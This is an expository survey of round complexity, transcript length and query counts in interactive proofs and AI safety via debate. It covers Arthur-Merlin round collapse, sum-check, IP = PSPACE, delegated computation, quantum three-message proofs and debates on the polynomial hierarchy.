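# Round complexity and transcript length in debate and interactive proofs

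## What counts as a round, a transcript and a query

An interactive proof is a conversation in which a verifier decides whether to accept a claim from a prover with far more computing power. The verifier does not trust the prover and could not do the prover's work itself. In a debate, two powerful parties argue for opposite answers to the same question, and a weak judge decides between them. Complexity theorists have studied interactive proofs since the mid-1980s. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge unaided.

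Debate and interactive proofs both let a weak party settle questions much harder than it could settle alone. This requires messages, writing and reading, which authors do not always measure in the same units.

### One prover and a verifier

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) sets out the basic model. Two machines, a prover and a verifier, share an input and take turns, starting with the verifier. On each turn, a machine computes, writes one message and waits for the reply. The prover has unlimited computing time. The verifier may flip coins, but its total computing time across all turns must be polynomial in the length of the input, meaning below some fixed power of that length.

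Such a protocol has to meet two conditions. Completeness means that when the claim is true, the honest prover gets the verifier to accept, except with very small probability. Soundness means that when the claim is false, no prover gets the verifier to accept, whatever its strategy, except with very small probability. Repeating the protocol and taking the majority verdict makes both errors smaller. The definition is asymmetric because it requires an honest prover who can convince the verifier that a true claim is true, but doesn't require anyone to convince the verifier that a false claim is false.

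*Interactive Proofs and Arthur-Merlin Games* (Beame and Ré, 2004) works through the standard example, which uses graphs. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose the prover claims that two given graphs are not isomorphic. The verifier secretly flips a coin to pick one of them, shuffles the names of its points at random and sends the result. The prover must say which graph the verifier picked. If the graphs are not isomorphic, an all-powerful prover always answers correctly. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover is right half the time.

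A cheating prover has a one-half chance of answering correctly for a single shuffled copy, so the verifier sends many copies in one message and requires a correct answer for each. With twenty copies, the prover's chance of cheating successfully is less than one in a million. The protocol still uses only two messages, but the transcript, the full record of messages in order, is twenty times as long.

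This protocol would prove nothing if the prover could see the coin. Goldwasser and colleagues let the verifier keep its coins private. Babai and Moran (1988) studied the public-coin alternative, the Arthur–Merlin game, in which the verifier (Arthur) sends only random bits and the prover (Merlin) sees them as soon as Arthur draws them, but not before. Goldwasser and Sipser proved that any claim with a private-coin proof also has a public-coin proof with at most two more messages. The graph problem above therefore has a public-coin proof too, though it uses a quite different protocol.

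The verifier still needs coins of some sort, as Beame and Ré show with a short argument. If the verifier flips none, the prover can work out every question in advance and send the whole conversation, questions and answers, as one message for the verifier to check. Interactive proofs without coins therefore cover only NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a short certificate that a machine can check in polynomial time. A conversation with one prover can do more than a written proof only if the prover cannot predict the questions.

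### Two debaters and a judge

In the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues describe, both debaters see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a judge picks the winner. The example question is where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska, and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge would probably pick Bali if the debate stopped after two statements, Alaska if it stopped after three, and Bali again if it stopped after four.

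In their theoretical analysis, Irving and colleagues replace the human with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) adapts completeness and soundness to this setting. If the claim is true, the honest debater arguing for it gets the judge to accept with probability well above one half, against every possible opponent. If the claim is false, the honest debater arguing against it keeps that probability well below one half, again against every opponent. This removes the asymmetry of the single-prover model, because an honest debater argues for the correct answer in both cases. The judge also no longer needs coin flips, because the opponent's free choice of objection provides the unpredictability that they did.

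A transcript is valid if at least one debater followed the honest strategy for the input. The judge must decide correctly on every valid transcript. If both debaters deviated from their honest strategies, the judge's decision is not guaranteed to be correct.

### Why the order of moves matters

A debate with perfect play amounts to a logical formula. Let Alice move first and argue that the claim is false, and let Bob reply and argue that it is true. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, write *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ for Alice's moves (in their notation, alphas) and *b*₁, …, *b*ₖ for Bob's (betas). Bob can force a win exactly when

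for every *a*₁ there is a *b*₁ such that … for every *a*ₖ there is a *b*ₖ such that the judge accepts.

Alice can force a win exactly when there is an *a*₁ such that for every *b*₁ … the judge rejects. The other debater can force a win exactly when for every *a*₁ there is a *b*₁ such that … the judge accepts. These conditions are negations of each other, so for any judging rule and any input, exactly one debater has a winning strategy. Every judging rule therefore decides some question, and the designer has to find a rule that decides the intended one.

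The order of "for every" and "there is" can change the verdict even when the judge's rule and the number of bits stay the same. Suppose Alice writes a bit *a*, Bob writes a bit *b*, and the judge accepts, and Bob wins, if the two are equal. If Alice goes first, Bob can copy her bit, so "for every *a* there is a *b* equal to *a*" is true. If Bob goes first, Alice can write the opposite of his bit, so "there is a *b* equal to every *a*" is false. If both write at once, neither can force a win.

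Merging turns can cause the same problem. Suppose Alice writes the bit *a*₁, Bob replies with the bit *b*, and Alice then writes the bit *a*₂. Bob wins if *b* equals *a*₂, and Alice wins otherwise. Alice can always win, because she sees *b* before she writes *a*₂ and can choose the other bit. If we save a turn by having Alice send both of her bits at the start, Bob sees *a*₂ before he replies, copies it and wins. Merging is harmless when one debater has two turns in a row, because that debater learns nothing new between them, but any other merge needs a proof that it is harmless.

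A player can always replace the conversation by writing out a full strategy in advance, but this can take far more bits than taking turns. Suppose Alice and Bob debate for ten rounds, and in each round Alice makes a one-bit move and Bob replies with one bit. The live debate takes 20 bits. To write down his whole strategy beforehand, Bob would need a reply for every sequence of moves Alice might have made so far. That takes 2 one-bit entries for the first round, 4 for the second, and so on up to 1,024 for the tenth, for a total of 2,046 bits. With a hundred rounds, no computer could store the table. Irving and colleagues make the same point with a tree of arguments. The full reason for an answer is the whole tree, which is far too large to show anyone, but a single path through it is good evidence if strong opponents chose each step.

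### Complexity classes and oracles

The polynomial hierarchy is the family of problems defined by a polynomial-time check preceded by a fixed number of alternating "for all" and "there exists" quantifiers. NP is near the bottom, with a single "there exists". Most complexity theorists believe that each further alternation adds new problems, though nobody has proved it.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve with memory polynomial in the input length, however long it takes. It contains the whole polynomial hierarchy. Examples from Irving and colleagues include playing Go perfectly with a cap on the number of moves, and simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps, provided the description of its state stays small. Shamir proved in 1992 that one prover and a randomised verifier can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE if the number of messages may grow polynomially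 with the input length. Debates with polynomially many turns also reach exactly PSPACE. The two models are therefore equally powerful when polynomially many turns are allowed, and any advantage of one over the other must lie in the resources it uses.

One large exception involves oracles, which are black boxes that answer a question in a single step without showing how they reached the answer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras use an oracle to represent human judgment. Their example is a contract drafted by a language model. A person, or in the worst case a court, must decide whether a clause means what it should, and there is no program for that judgment that a prover could analyze algebraically. A single character can matter, and misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions.

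A result relativizes if it still holds when all parties can consult the same oracle, for any choice of oracle. Shamir's theorem does not relativize. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain the difficulty with a computation that asks a random oracle many questions and gives the wrong output if even one answer is wrong. A verifier with no shortcut for checking the oracle's answers has to check every one, so it saves no work. According to *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), the obstacle remains even if the protocol only has to withstand cheating provers with limited computing power. Under some conditions, competing debaters can get around it because one of them has a reason to point out the wrong answer. Theorems about interactive proofs therefore carry over to human oversight if they relativize; whether the others do depends on the computation.

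### Turns, rounds and bits

A turn is one message by one party, and a round is one turn by each of the two parties. Beame and Ré instead use "round" for an uninterrupted run of messages in one direction, and warn that these are "not round-trips". This is useful because each such run matches one "for all" or "there exists" in the polynomial hierarchy. Leshkowitz (2022), in *Round Complexity Versus Randomness Complexity in Interactive Proofs*, also counts each message as a round. The graph protocol above therefore has two rounds by their definitions, but one if a round includes a turn by each party.

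Babai and Moran call the number of moves the "length" of a game and the total length of the strings its "size", so their "size", not their "length", corresponds to transcript length. Irving and colleagues use "two round debate" for a debate in which each side makes one statement, but elsewhere use "a single round" for a complete play of the game. In the 2023 model of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, both debaters send a message in every round, and neither sees the other's message until the round is over, so a statement and a reply to it take two rounds, each with one empty message.

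The 2026 paper on debate query complexity, the number of bits that a judge must read, is the easiest to misread. There each move is a single bit and the debaters alternate strictly, so *k* rounds make a transcript of exactly 2*k* bits. Suppose Alice writes out a calculation of 1,000 bits and Bob answers with a 10-bit pointer to an error. As ordinary messages that is one round. In the one-bit model it is about 1,010 rounds, most of them with filler from Bob. A bound on rounds in that paper is really a bound on writing, and says little about how often the debaters must wait for each other. (The paper also states at one point that the debaters do not know the input and at another that they both see it. Its proofs need them to see it.)

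The difference matters because the number of turns affects waiting time, while transcript length, measured in bits, affects how much the parties must write, send and store. A party whose reply depends on the previous message cannot start before that message arrives, and extra hardware does not help. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, treats the number of rounds as a fundamental measure of a protocol's efficiency. A transcript can be long even when there are few turns, as with the twenty shuffled graphs.

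The amount a judge reads is measured separately, because a judge need not read everything. In a query, the judge reads one bit of the input or the transcript, and an adaptive judge chooses each bit based on those already read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues focus on the number of queries in their 2026 paper because human time is typically among the most expensive resources, and their measure does not limit how much the debaters write. A message that the judge skips may still affect the outcome, since a later message can depend on it.

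"Query" can also mean a question put to an oracle, and that question can be long. If the oracle is a human rater, a single query may require reading a whole clause of a contract. In the 2023 paper's training scheme, only the judge's oracle queries take human time, because the debaters answer their own by predicting what a person would say. A judge who makes three oracle queries does a very different amount of work from one who reads three bits, so a comparison between protocols has to count the two kinds of query separately.

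For any protocol, we need evidence of how many rounds it takes to reach a reliable decision, how long the transcript must be, and how much of it the judge must read.

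## One prover: when rounds can be merged and when many are needed

With one prover, any interactive proof with a fixed number of turns can be reduced to two messages. When the number of turns grows with the input, nobody knows a general way to cut it to a constant, and the known proofs for the hardest problems all have a growing number of turns. The obstacle is transcript length. Each merger of turns multiplies the length of the messages, so merging a growing number of turns this way makes the messages too long.

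### From private coins to public coins

Merging turns makes the verifier reveal its coins earlier. This makes sense only if the prover was going to see the coins anyway, and Goldreich and Leshkowitz (2016) remark in *On Emulating Interactive Proofs with Public Coins* that nobody has a direct method for merging turns when the coins are private. The first step is therefore Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion, which makes the coins public and adds at most two messages.

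The conversion replaces a guessing test with a counting test. To test the claim that two graphs are not isomorphic, the private-coin verifier secretly shuffles one of them and asks the prover which one it was. Arnon and Rothblum, in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*, count the messages that this verifier might send. If each graph has *n* points and no symmetries, the *n*! ways of renaming its points all give different results. There are then 2·*n*! possible messages if the graphs are not isomorphic, *n*! from each graph, but only *n*! if they are isomorphic, because both graphs produce the same messages. The prover can therefore support its claim by showing that the set of possible messages is large.

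Hashing lets the verifier test the set's size without listing its members. With six points, the set has 1,440 members if the claim is true and 720 if it is false. The verifier picks a random hash function, which assigns each possible message a number from 1 to 4,096, and a random target number. The prover must produce a possible message that hashes to the target, together with the renaming that yields it. The probability that such a message exists is at most 720/4,096, or about 18%, if the set has 720 members, and at least 29% if it has 1,440, even after allowing for members that share a number. The verifier runs several hundred such trials in parallel and accepts if the prover succeeds in more than, say, 23% of them. The verifier sends only random bits, and seeing them does not help the prover cheat.

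In most protocols some of the verifier's messages are more likely than others, so the prover makes a claim about the number of coin sequences rather than the number of messages. It claims that many coin sequences lead the original verifier to accept. It sorts the verifier's possible first messages into groups, so that all messages in a group have roughly the same number of accepting coin sequences behind them, and announces the size of each group. The verifier checks that the sizes add up to the claim, takes the group with the largest total and uses hashing to draw a message from it. The prover answers that message as it would in the original protocol. The claim now covers only the coin sequences that fit the conversation so far, and the parties repeat the procedure for the next round. At the end one coin sequence remains, and the verifier checks it by running the original verifier's program.

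A dishonest prover can exploit the groups that the verifier doesn't choose. If all the accepting sequences lie in one group, the prover can claim nearly as many for each of the others, and the verifier doesn't check those claims. With *n* coins there are about *n* groups, so the prover can overstate the count by a factor of about *n* in each round, or about *n*^*r* over *r* rounds. The original protocol must start with at least that large a ratio between its chances of accepting true and false claims. Parallel repetition can achieve this ratio, but it lengthens the transcript. Goldreich and Leshkowitz have the verifier choose a group at random, with probability proportional to its claimed total. The prover then gains only a constant factor per round, and they prove that their method must lose some constant factor per round.

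The conversion can also improve completeness. *6.841 Advanced Complexity Theory* (Sudan and Glasser, 2007) presents a version in which the original verifier may err on both true and false claims, but the public-coin verifier never rejects a true claim when the prover is honest.

According to Arnon and Rothblum, the conversion can make the honest prover's running time grow faster than any polynomial, which matters if the prover is a real computer rather than an all-powerful one. Vadhan showed that if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, some protocols have no efficient conversion that treats the original parties as black boxes. Arnon and Rothblum give an efficient conversion for protocols in which it is easy to estimate how many coin sequences fit a partial transcript, but it turns a protocol with *r* rounds and *m* bits of communication into one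 with 2*rm* rounds. For example, a protocol with three rounds and 1,000 bits becomes one with 6,000 rounds.

### Moving the verifier's coins forward

In one example of a three-message public-coin proof, the prover sends a 10-bit message *p*, the verifier sends a random string, and the prover sends an answer. An honest prover with a true claim always succeeds. When the claim is false, the prover has an acceptable answer for at most half of the random strings, whichever *p* it chose.

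If the verifier simply spoke first, the prover could choose *p* to suit the random string. For example, if the prover wins when *p* matches the first ten bits of the string, its chance of winning would rise from 1 in 1,024 to 100%.

Babai and Moran prevent this by running many copies that share the same *p*. The verifier sends 12 independent random strings. The prover replies with a single *p* and 12 answers, one for each string, and the verifier accepts only if all 12 copies accept. For any particular *p*, the probability that all 12 strings leave an acceptable answer is at most 2⁻¹². The prover has 2¹⁰ choices of *p*, and the probability that at least one of them works is at most the sum of their individual probabilities:

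2¹⁰ × 2⁻¹² = 1/4.

This step is the union bound. It holds no matter how the prover uses the random strings to choose *p*, because the sum covers every possible *p*. In the matching game, one *p* would now have to match all 12 strings, so the strings would have to share the same first ten bits, which happens with probability 2⁻¹¹⁰.

With 20 copies instead of 12, the error bound falls from 1/4 to about one in a thousand. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam (2020) state the general rule in *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* If the prover's opening message has *n* bits, *n*² copies cut the error for each possible message to 2^(−*n*²), so the total over all 2^*n* messages is at most 2^(*n*−*n*²), which is still tiny. If an honest prover sometimes fails, the verifier can accept when a majority of copies succeed instead of requiring all of them.

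The protocol now has two messages instead of three, but a longer transcript. If each random string and each answer is 100 bits long, the original transcript has 210 bits. The merged one has 1,200 bits of random strings, 10 bits for *p* and 1,200 bits of answers, for a total of 2,410.

If everyone trusts a published random string, it can replace the verifier's opening message in a two-message proof. The prover's reply then becomes a written proof that later readers can check, a practical advantage that Babai and Moran illustrate with a Geiger counter. The substitution doesn't work if the verifier has to draw new coins after hearing from the prover.

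In *Trade-offs in Distributed Interactive Proofs*, Crescenzi, Fraigniaud and Paz (2019) study how much merging rounds lengthens the messages when the verifier is a network of *n* computers, each of which sees only its own part of the network and receives its own message from the prover. They turn any proof with three or four messages of *s* bits per computer into one with two messages, but the length rises to the order of *n*·*s*² bits. This is consistent with the union bound, because the prover's opening messages total *ns* bits, so the verifier needs about *ns* copies, each with an *s*-bit answer. For the problem of checking whether a network is symmetric, other researchers had found a three-message proof with about log *n* bits per computer and a two-message proof with about *n* log *n*. In a network of 1,000 computers, these are roughly 10 bits and 10,000 bits per computer.

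The union bound also requires soundness against every prover, however powerful. Many cryptographic protocols are sound only against efficient provers, so cheating answers may exist as long as no efficient prover can find them. When such answers exist for most or all of the random strings, the union bound has no small probabilities to add up. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam cite a four-message protocol, due to Wee, that becomes unsound after merging, under standard computational assumptions. They also prove that merging preserves this weaker kind of soundness in the public-coin protocols they study if one-way functions do not exist, although most of cryptography assumes that they do.

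### Why the number of merges must stay fixed

In a longer conversation, each swap removes two turns. If the order is verifier, prover, verifier, prover, swapping the middle two turns gives verifier, verifier, prover, prover, and adjacent turns by the same party combine, leaving two turns. Repeating this procedure reduces any larger number of turns to two, as long as the number is fixed in advance. This is Babai and Moran's Collapse Theorem. It has no known counterpart for debates, where each extra turn probably allows more problems to be decided.

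Each swap lengthens the transcript because the parties must play everything after the swapped message once for each copy. If each swap takes 12 copies, two swaps take 144 copies of the final turns, three take 1,728, and ten take about 62 billion. More generally, if each swap multiplies the later messages by a polynomial in the input length, the total growth is still polynomial for a fixed number of swaps, but not if the number of swaps grows with the input.

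Babai and Moran found a way to halve the number of turns even when that number grows with the input length. They divide the conversation into groups of four turns, and within each group the verifier sends coins for many copies at once. The prover makes one choice for all the copies and answers each of them. The verifier then picks one copy at random to continue, and the parties drop the others before the next group begins, so the number of copies does not build up.

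A cheating prover could now do badly on most copies but very well on a few. The proof shows that for almost all of the verifier's coin tosses, the prover can greatly improve its chances on only a small fraction of the copies, so the randomly chosen copy is probably one where it has gained little. Its chances can still rise by a modest factor in every group, so the parties first repeat the whole protocol until the error is below roughly *t*⁻*ᵗ*, where *t* is the number of turns. This takes on the order of *t* log *t* repetitions, which is still polynomial.

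The parties can halve the number of turns again, but each halving starts from the longer messages that the previous one produced. Suppose one halving squares the message length *L*. Three halvings then give *L*⁸, which is still polynomial but hardly practical. Getting from *t* turns to a constant number takes about log₂ *t* halvings, which give a length of about *L*^*t*. The theorem can therefore reduce 1,000*n* turns to *n*, but not *n* turns to two.

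### What many rounds buy: the sum-check protocol

Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced the sum-check protocol, which uses many rounds to let a verifier check a sum too large for it to compute. The prover claims a value for the sum of a polynomial over every assignment of 0 or 1 to its variables. With 100 variables, the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms. Each round removes one variable, so after 100 rounds the verifier only has to evaluate the polynomial at one point.

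Take the polynomial *g* = *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃. Over the eight assignments of 0 and 1 to the variables, *x*₁*x*₂ contributes 2 and *x*₃ contributes 4, so the sum is 6. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so the parties work in a field with elements 0 to 100.

In the first round the prover replaces *x*₁ with *X* and sums over the other two variables, which gives the polynomial 2*X* + 2. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, 2 + 4 = 6. It then draws a random number from the field, say 5, and substitutes it for *X*. The prover must now show that the sum with *x*₁ = 5 is 2·5 + 2 = 12, which is a claim about only two variables. The full run follows.

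| Round | Prover sends | Verifier checks | Verifier draws | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2*X* + 2 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 5 | 12 |
| 2 | 10*X* + 1 | 1 + 11 = 12 | 7 | 71 |
| 3 | *X* + 35 | 35 + 36 = 71 | 20 | 55 |

No variables are left, so the verifier computes *g*(5, 7, 20) = 5·7 + 20 = 55 itself. This matches the final claim, so the verifier accepts.

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 7. It can't send 2*X* + 2, because the values at 0 and 1 would add up to 6. It could send 3*X* + 2, whose values are 2 and 5. This passes the check, but it agrees with the true polynomial only at *X* = 0. If the verifier draws 0, the prover's new claim is true and the prover can play honestly from then on. If the verifier draws 5, the prover has claimed 17 when the true value is 12, and it has to defend another false claim in the next round.

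The same reasoning covers any lie. The prover's message must be a polynomial of degree at most one, and two different such polynomials agree at no more than one point. Each round therefore gives the prover at most one chance in 101 to turn a false claim into a true one. If this never happens, the verifier detects the lie when it evaluates *g* itself. Over three rounds the error is at most 3/101, or about 3%. A larger field reduces the error without adding rounds. With a prime near 2⁶¹, the bound is around 10⁻¹⁸, and each number in the transcript takes 61 bits instead of 7.

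The order of turns is essential here, because a prover that knew the verifier would draw 5 could send 58*X* + 25. Modulo 101, this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 are 25 and 83, which add up to 7 as the false claim requires. Its value at 5 is the correct 12, so the prover would escape detection after one round. To send all its coins first, the verifier would need the copies that merging requires, and with one round per variable their number grows exponentially.

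### How sum-check leads to IP = PSPACE

To use sum-check on logical problems, the parties translate a formula into a polynomial that equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. "And" becomes multiplication, "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*, and "*a* or *b*" becomes *a* + *b* − *ab*. For example, "(*x*₁ and *x*₂) or *x*₃" becomes *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃ − *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃. Summing this polynomial over all assignments gives 5, the number of ways to make the formula true. Sum-check lets a prover show how many solutions a formula has, or that it has none.

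Because the arithmetic is modulo a prime, a poorly chosen prime can make a false claim about the number of solutions look true. Modulo 101, a formula with exactly 101 solutions would look like one with no solutions. The parties can use a prime larger than the number of assignments, or the verifier can pick a smaller one at random after the prover has committed to its claim.

Problems in PSPACE correspond to formulas with a long string of quantifiers, such as "for every *x*₁ there is an *x*₂ such that for every *x*₃ …". A "for every" becomes the product of the polynomial's values at 0 and 1, and a "there is" becomes the "or" of the same two values. Both multiply the two values, which can double the degree in every remaining variable. After 30 quantifiers the degree could reach a billion, and the prover could no longer write the polynomial down.

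Shamir found a way to keep the degree low, and Shen soon simplified it. For the numbers 0 and 1, *x*² equals *x*, so higher powers of a variable are unnecessary. If *p* is the current polynomial, the parties replace it with

(1 − *x*)·*p*(0) + *x*·*p*(1),

where *p*(0) and *p*(1) are its values when *x* is set to 0 and 1. The new polynomial has the same values at 0 and 1 but only degree one in *x*. The verifier can check each replacement in a round much like a sum-check round. For a formula with *m* quantifiers, the parties do this for every open variable at every level, which adds about *m*²/2 rounds. Counting the solutions of a formula with 60 variables takes 60 rounds, while deciding one with 60 quantifiers takes 1,890.

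Every problem in PSPACE therefore has an interactive proof. Conversely, every problem with an interactive proof is in PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can compute the prover's best strategy by going through the tree of possible conversations one path at a time. Together these results give Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs.

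The last step of the protocol also explains why the theorem doesn't extend to oracles. The verifier evaluates a polynomial at points such as (5, 7, 20), but an oracle that answers only yes-or-no questions about bit strings doesn't provide values at those points.

### Fewer rounds, longer messages

Sum-check can remove several variables in one round. In the example above, the prover could leave both *x*₁ and *x*₂ open and send 2*XY* + 1. Its values at the four combinations of 0 and 1 are 1, 1, 1 and 3, which again add up to 6. The verifier draws two numbers at once, and the protocol finishes in two rounds instead of three.

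A polynomial with *k* open variables, each of degree at most one, has 2^*k* coefficients. For 60 variables the trade-off looks like this.

| Variables per round | Rounds | Coefficients the prover sends in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 120 |
| 2 | 30 | 120 |
| 5 | 12 | 384 |
| 10 | 6 | 6,144 |
| 20 | 3 | about 3.1 million |
| 60 | 1 | about 10¹⁸ |

The error bound is 60 divided by the size of the field in every row. Handling two variables at a time halves the number of rounds with no drawback, and a six-round protocol still needs only a few thousand coefficients. With fewer than six rounds, the messages soon become too long to send.

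The verifier can read only polynomially many coefficients, so it can remove about log *n* of the *n* variables per round. Leshkowitz describes a version for showing that a formula has no solutions. It packs log *n* variables into one symbol with *n* possible values, runs sum-check on the symbols and finishes in *n*/log *n* rounds.

The main theorem of the same paper extends this saving to every interactive proof. If the verifier tosses *r* coins, there is a public-coin proof with on the order of *r*/log *r* rounds and about *r* coins, however many rounds the original had. In a simplified version with private coins, the prover proposes long continuations of the conversation, each with probability at least 1/*r* given the conversation so far. The verifier jumps ahead to a continuation that is consistent with its coins, or sends its own next message if there is none. Each iteration reduces the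 probability of the conversation by a factor of about *r*. After about *r*/log *r* iterations, the probability has fallen to 2^(−*r*), so only one coin sequence is still consistent with the conversation, and the conversation is complete.

Going from there to two messages takes the verifier much more time. Leshkowitz notes that a proof with *m* rounds has a two-message version if the verifier may take time *n*^*O*(*m*). For *n*/log *n* rounds of sum-check, this is 2^*O*(*n*), comparable to trying all 2^*n* assignments, so merging loses everything the interaction gained. A much faster method is unlikely, because constant-round proofs that formulas have no solutions would collapse the polynomial hierarchy.

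### Round counts for delegated computation

The provers in these theorems may need exponential time. If a client pays a service to run a program and prove the result, the service must be able to produce the proof, and checking it must take less time than running the program. Arnon and Rothblum use the term "doubly efficient" for proofs in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in nearly linear time. Soundness must still hold against cheating provers with unlimited computing power.

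*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) gave a protocol for computations written as circuits. A circuit consists of layers of simple gates, and its depth *d* is the number of layers. The prover starts with a claim about the output. Each gate takes its inputs from the layer below, so the parties can write a claim about one layer as a sum over the layer below and run sum-check on it. This leaves a claim about the lower layer, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim about the input, which the verifier can check by itself.

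For a circuit with *S* gates arranged in *d* layers, each layer takes on the order of log *S* rounds, so the whole proof takes on the order of *d* log *S* rounds. In a streamlined version, a circuit with 100 layers of a million gates each needs about 40 rounds per layer, or 4,000 in total. The prover's time is polynomial in *S*, the communication is *d* times a power of log *S*, and the verifier's time is (*n* + *d*) times a power of log *S*, where *n* is the input length.

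The circuit must be log-space uniform, meaning that a machine with memory on the order of log *S* can generate its description. Without such a condition, the verifier might have to read the whole circuit, which would take as long as running it. The protocol is most useful for computations that parallelize well, since these have shallow circuits. If each step depends on the one before, the depth can be close to the running time, in which case the verifier saves little time.

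Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum (2016), in *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation*, removed the dependence on depth for computations that use little memory. Let a program run for *T* steps with *S* bits of memory. For a parameter δ between 0 and 1/2, their protocol has these costs:

- (1/δ)^*O*(1/δ) rounds
- *T*^*O*(δ) · poly(*S*) bits of communication
- verifier time of *n* · polylog(*T*) + *T*^*O*(δ) · poly(*S*)
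- prover time of *T*^(1+*O*(δ)) · poly(*S*)

Here poly means a fixed power of a quantity, and polylog means a fixed power of its logarithm. If δ is constant, so is the number of rounds. A smaller δ shortens the messages but steeply increases the number of rounds, because 1/δ appears in the exponent. For the verifier to run in nearly linear time, *T* must be polynomial in *n*, and *S* must be below a sufficiently small fixed power of *n*. This excludes programs that need as much memory as their input takes up.

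The protocol divides the computation into about *T*^δ segments, and the prover sends the contents of the memory at each boundary. Checking every segment separately would be sound but would save no work, and checking one at random would usually miss an error confined to a single segment. The technical core of the paper is a way to check all the segments together with much less work. Applying it recursively, about 1/δ times, reduces the segments to a size that the verifier can handle. Memory must be limited because each boundary message contains all *S* bits.

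### Quantum proofs need only three messages

Kitaev and Watrous proved in 2000 that when the prover and verifier can exchange quantum states, any interactive proof can be converted into an equivalent one with three messages. Jain, Ji, Upadhyay and Watrous later showed that quantum interactive proofs can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, the same class as classical ones. Three quantum messages can therefore replace a polynomial number of classical rounds.

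Kempe, Kobayashi, Matsumoto and Vidick (2009) gave a method that halves the number of messages at each step. The prover first sends the state that the verifier's memory and the message would have halfway through the original conversation. The verifier then flips a coin. On heads, the parties play the second half forward, and the verifier checks that it ends in acceptance. On tails, they play the first half backward, and the verifier checks that its memory returns to the correct starting state. If the claim is false, no halfway state is sure to pass both tests.

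A classical version of this trick would fail because a prover who supplies the verifier's memory can also choose the verifier's coin flips. In the quantum version, the coins start in an even superposition of heads and tails, and running the protocol backward reveals whether the prover has tampered with that superposition.

If the honest prover always succeeds, each halving of the number of messages preserves at least a quarter of the gap between the acceptance probabilities for true and false claims. Going from *r* messages to three takes about log₂ *r* halvings, so the gap shrinks by a factor of at most about *r*². Running a polynomial number of copies in parallel can restore it. The classical method multiplies the number of copies at every merge, but here the parties can wait until after the last halving to repeat the protocol.

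Wood (2026), in *Quantum Interactive Proofs of Proximity*, adapts this method to verifiers that read only part of the input. In an interactive proof of proximity, the verifier has to reject only inputs that are far from every correct one, and both its queries and the communication should be much smaller than the input. Wood turns any public-coin quantum proof of this kind with *r* rounds into one with three, and the number of queries, the communication and the running time grow by a factor polynomial in *r*. (The method that Wood adapts counts single messages.)

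This factor matters more here than in ordinary interactive proofs. If *r* is a power of log *n*, the factor is too, and it hardly affects the total. If *r* is a power of *n*, the factor could push the total above the length of the input, and the verifier would do better to read the input.

The main protocol in Wood's paper is in the favourable range. It applies to properties that log-space uniform circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth can decide, and it builds on a classical proof of proximity that uses Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's protocol. Its number of queries, communication and running time are each about *n*^(2/5), ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with about √*n* for the best classical protocol. The original version takes a number of rounds polynomial in log *n*, and the three-round version has the same *n*^(2/5) bound.

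## Two opposed debaters: what each extra turn adds

With two debaters, a debate with more turns can probably settle harder questions. For any fixed *k*, debates with *k* turns decide the problems on the *k*-th level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the input length, debates decide all of PSPACE. Both results assume an efficient judge who reads the whole transcript and never makes a mistake.

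### One turn, one level

The hierarchy grew out of a question Meyer and Stockmeyer asked in 1972 about how hard it is to recognize a minimal logical formula, meaning one with no shorter equivalent (Fortnow, 2005, *Beyond NP*). Neither a "yes" nor a "no" answer seems to have a short certificate that a machine can check efficiently.

Two turns of debate can settle whether a formula is minimal. Alice, who says it is not, writes a shorter formula and claims that it is equivalent. Bob replies with values for the variables on which the two formulas disagree, and the judge evaluates both. If the original is "*x* or *y*" and Alice offers "*x*", Bob answers "*x* false, *y* true", which makes the original true and Alice's formula false. If the original is "(*x* and *y*) or (*x* and not *y*)" and Alice offers "*x*", Bob cannot answer because the two formulas are equivalent.

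Some problems, such as deciding whether a family of sets has VC dimension at least *d*, seem to need a third turn. The VC dimension is a measure from learning theory of how rich the family is. It is at least *d* if there are *d* points such that, for every subset of them, some set in the family contains the points in that subset and none of the rest. One debater names the *d* points, the other picks a subset, and the first names a matching set. When the family is described by a circuit, this problem is among the hardest on the third level of the polynomial hierarchy.

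Stockmeyer and Wrathall proved in the 1970s that levels of the polynomial hierarchy correspond to alternating quantifiers. Drucker restates this result for debates in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*. A problem has a *k*-turn debate with an efficient judge exactly when it is on the *k*-th level (Drucker calls turns "rounds"). Which debater goes first depends on the problem.

A general method for removing a turn would collapse the hierarchy. Suppose we could turn any four-turn debate into a three-turn debate with the same debater opening. The last four turns of a five-turn debate are a debate about an input that includes the opening statement, so we could cut them to three. That would leave four turns in total, which we could again cut to three. Repeating this would reduce any fixed number of turns to three, so all the higher levels would equal the third. Most complexity theorists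 think no such collapse happens at any level.

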